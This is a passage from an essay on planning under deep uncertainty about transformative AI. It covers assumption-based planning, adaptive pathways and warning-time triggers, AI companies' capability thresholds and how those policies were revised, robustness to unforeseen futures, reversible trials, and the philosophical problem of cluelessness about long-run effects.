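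*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002) starts from an existing plan. The planner lists the plan's assumptions and picks out those that are load-bearing, meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable to events. Dewar's example is a dinner date that depends on an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, because it makes the assumption that the car will run more likely to hold. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action, because it helps if the assumption fails. A signpost is an observable warning that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain for someone who has booked a table outdoors.

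Suppose a government plans to tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income once machines do most of the work. It is assuming that the state will still be able and willing to make the companies pay. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment gives reason to doubt this. Writing the payments into the constitution would be a shaping action. Giving citizens shares in the companies now, while the state still needs their work, would be a hedging action. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages could be a signpost.

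### Pathways and warning times

Haasnoot and colleagues combine signposts with a map of possible next steps. Each action has a tipping point, the condition under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. A trigger is the signpost value at which people start the next action. The planner needs only a rough date for the tipping point, because someone will be monitoring the signpost.

Their example is the IJsselmeer, a large lake in the Netherlands that protects the surrounding land from floods and stores fresh water. They estimated that existing arrangements would suffice for about thirty years and that improvements could add ten. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea and build higher dikes, or keep it low with large pumps. The pumps would rule out storing extra water by raising the lake. The planners therefore have to decide what to build now, what to do now to keep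 a later choice open, and what to postpone.

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. In the highest scenario for the Netherlands, the sea rises 85 centimetres by 2100, or about a centimetre a year. If a dike takes twenty years to build, work has to start when the water is some 20 centimetres below the dangerous level. For a quantity that doubles every d months, with a response that takes L months, the trigger has to be at

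1 / 2^(L/d)

of the dangerous level. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate and the relevant AI capability doubles every four months, negotiations have to begin when the capability is at 1/64 of that level. Many people would then reasonably doubt that there was any danger.

There is little direct evidence that planning this way produces better results. Haasnoot and colleagues quote Dewar and others as saying that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they present their own Dutch plan as an illustration. Sea level is also an unusually convenient signpost, because it changes slowly and anyone can measure it.

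### Preparations that cannot wait

All these methods require most of the work to happen before the transition. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people can leave some of it to a superintelligence that does what they intend. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching harder for drugs by hand today will matter only until then. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because they expect it to arrive late.

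Other problems may arise before the superintelligence that could solve them. A group might use less capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence when it came. Some rules are also easier to set now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has been in force for nearly sixty years. Negotiating treaties, training officials and replacing leaders all take months or years, however fast AI works. If events had moved ten times as fast in 1962, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

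Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of controlling all the world's resources after the singularity, and its rival has the other 80 per cent. Each values a share s of those resources at √s, because each additional share matters less than the one before. The weaker country would value a guaranteed fifth at √0.2, or 0.45, and the gamble at 0.2. The stronger would value a guaranteed four-fifths at 0.89 and the gamble at 0.8. Both therefore gain by agreeing in advance to split the resources 20 to 80. Once one country has won, it can keep everything and has no selfish reason to share. The agreement therefore has to bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very difficult.

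They also suggest agreeing now on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, people may treat each advance as too small to need a response. But the measurement would depend heavily on the judgement of whoever makes it, as with Anthropic's index.

### Triggers that their owners can rewrite

AI companies already have triggers of this kind, called capability thresholds. A developer defines a level of dangerous ability in advance and promises to act if a model reaches it, for example by improving security, restricting access or stopping.

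In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

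There is a reasonable case for this change. If rivals carry on, one company's pause may only put less careful developers ahead, and an adaptive plan is supposed to change as people learn. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing puts a company at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. Anyone who relied on the pledge found that the company could withdraw it because of competition.

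In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber security, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would have the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI acted on its threshold when it could have rewritten it, which is some evidence that such thresholds can work. However, OpenAI could still sell the model, so the episode doesn't show what the company would do if a threshold required it to give up a product. Since 2025 the framework has also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

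A company has a selfish reason to obey its own trigger only if the response would hurt it less than breaking the promise. Restricting a few features does the company little harm, while a long pause could make it lose its place in the industry. A law can penalize companies that break the promise, and an agreement among all the leading developers can make a pause less damaging because nobody falls behind. Governments can rewrite laws too, but they usually have to do it in public and with the consent of more people.

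### Futures that nobody listed

A policy that does well in 2,278 futures may fail in one that nobody thought to include. In their demonstration, Lempert and colleagues kept only futures with 7 to 15 billion people in poorer countries in 2050 and 700 million to 1.5 billion in richer ones. They suggested that further judgements could narrow the set, for example that economic growth was unlikely to average more than 4 per cent a year over the century. These limits are sensible for a study of pollution, but they would exclude the world of *The Age of Em*, which has trillions of minds and an economy that doubles every month.

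Lempert and colleagues asked a group of RAND experts to invent surprises, and the group proposed a leap in clean technology, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing familiar to us. Safety Valve still did fairly well in all three cases. The virtual generation comes close to a post-singularity world, but the model could represent it only by changing what decision-makers wanted from 2030 onwards, and otherwise still described an economy of ordinary humans.

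They also advise analysts to keep doubtful futures in the set, since leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one. This advice helps only with futures someone can describe. Dewar concedes that no planner can identify every way a plan might fail.

A better reply is to favour steps that people can reverse, because that gives some protection even against failures nobody imagined. Suppose a country could hand its courts to AI permanently, gaining 100 if this works and losing 100 if it doesn't. It could instead run a trial and keep enough trained human judges to take over again. If keeping those judges uses up 10 and a failed trial does another 10 of damage, the country gains 90 if the trial works and loses 20 if it fails. The trial's largest regret is 20, compared with 100 for the permanent change and 100 for refusing to try, and working this out doesn't require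 a list of the ways an AI judge might go wrong.

The reserve is valuable only if someone notices the failure and still has the power to act. It also has to last, but judges who never hear a case lose their skills. A country that pays for such reserves throughout its economy may fall behind one that doesn't. Caution also delays benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so if a new technology could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million deaths that it could have prevented.

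### Cluelessness

*Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, examines a deeper difficulty, which is that our acts have effects that continue for centuries and may far outweigh the ones we can foresee. Helping someone across a road may slightly change when other people meet, and so which children are born. Greaves argues that we can treat such possibilities as balanced, because we have no more reason to expect a worse result than a better one. The hard cases are those in which we have real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. For example, giving out mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of later populations, and people disagree about whether that would be good.

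Research that makes AI more reliable may be another hard case. It could prevent a takeover, or it could make AI easier to sell and so speed up a dangerous race. Suppose the research has a near-term benefit of 10 and a distant effect of either +1,000 or −1,000, and q is the chance that the distant effect is good. The expected value is

10 + (2q − 1) × 1,000

If informed people put q anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent, the answer lies between −390 and +410, and the benefit we can foresee hardly affects that range. Greaves therefore comes close to the unwelcome conclusion of Bostrom's reductio, that we have no basis for choosing between acts, but does not claim that nothing can be predicted.

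Regret tables have this problem too. Scoring the treaty at 60 requires knowing roughly what a treaty would do in a world with one dominant, unreliable AI. If nobody knows, the true score might be 0 or 100, and the regrets calculated from the 60 mean very little.

Some distant effects are easier to predict than others. If everyone dies in 2030, there will almost certainly be no humans in 2130. Someone who wants humanity to survive can therefore be confident that preventing extinction in 2030 makes it more likely that humans will exist in 2130, but not that their world will be a good one.

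For other choices, people can try to leave the decision to those who will know more. Lempert and colleagues define the purpose of long-term policy analysis as choosing near-term actions that shape the options of future generations. But leaving decisions to later people assumes that they will use their options well. A government that builds the means to shut down any dangerous AI also gives its successors the means to shut down their opponents' AI. Keeping an option open also has distant effects, and we may be clueless about those too.

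Waiting can also remove options. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of agreements that become impossible once someone has won. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. They add that inflexibility can be an advantage in bargaining. When two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly can't swerve will win if the other can. Similarly, a country that reserves the right to leave an AI treaty at any time will find it harder to persuade its rivals to sign.

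Keeping most options open may therefore require permanently ruling out a few. Democracies can correct their mistakes partly because their constitutions forbid governments to silence minorities or ignore election results. A binding rule that no single group may take permanent control of the most powerful AI could protect later choices in the same way. Its supporters would have to give up the option of exempting themselves before they knew who would be able to take control.
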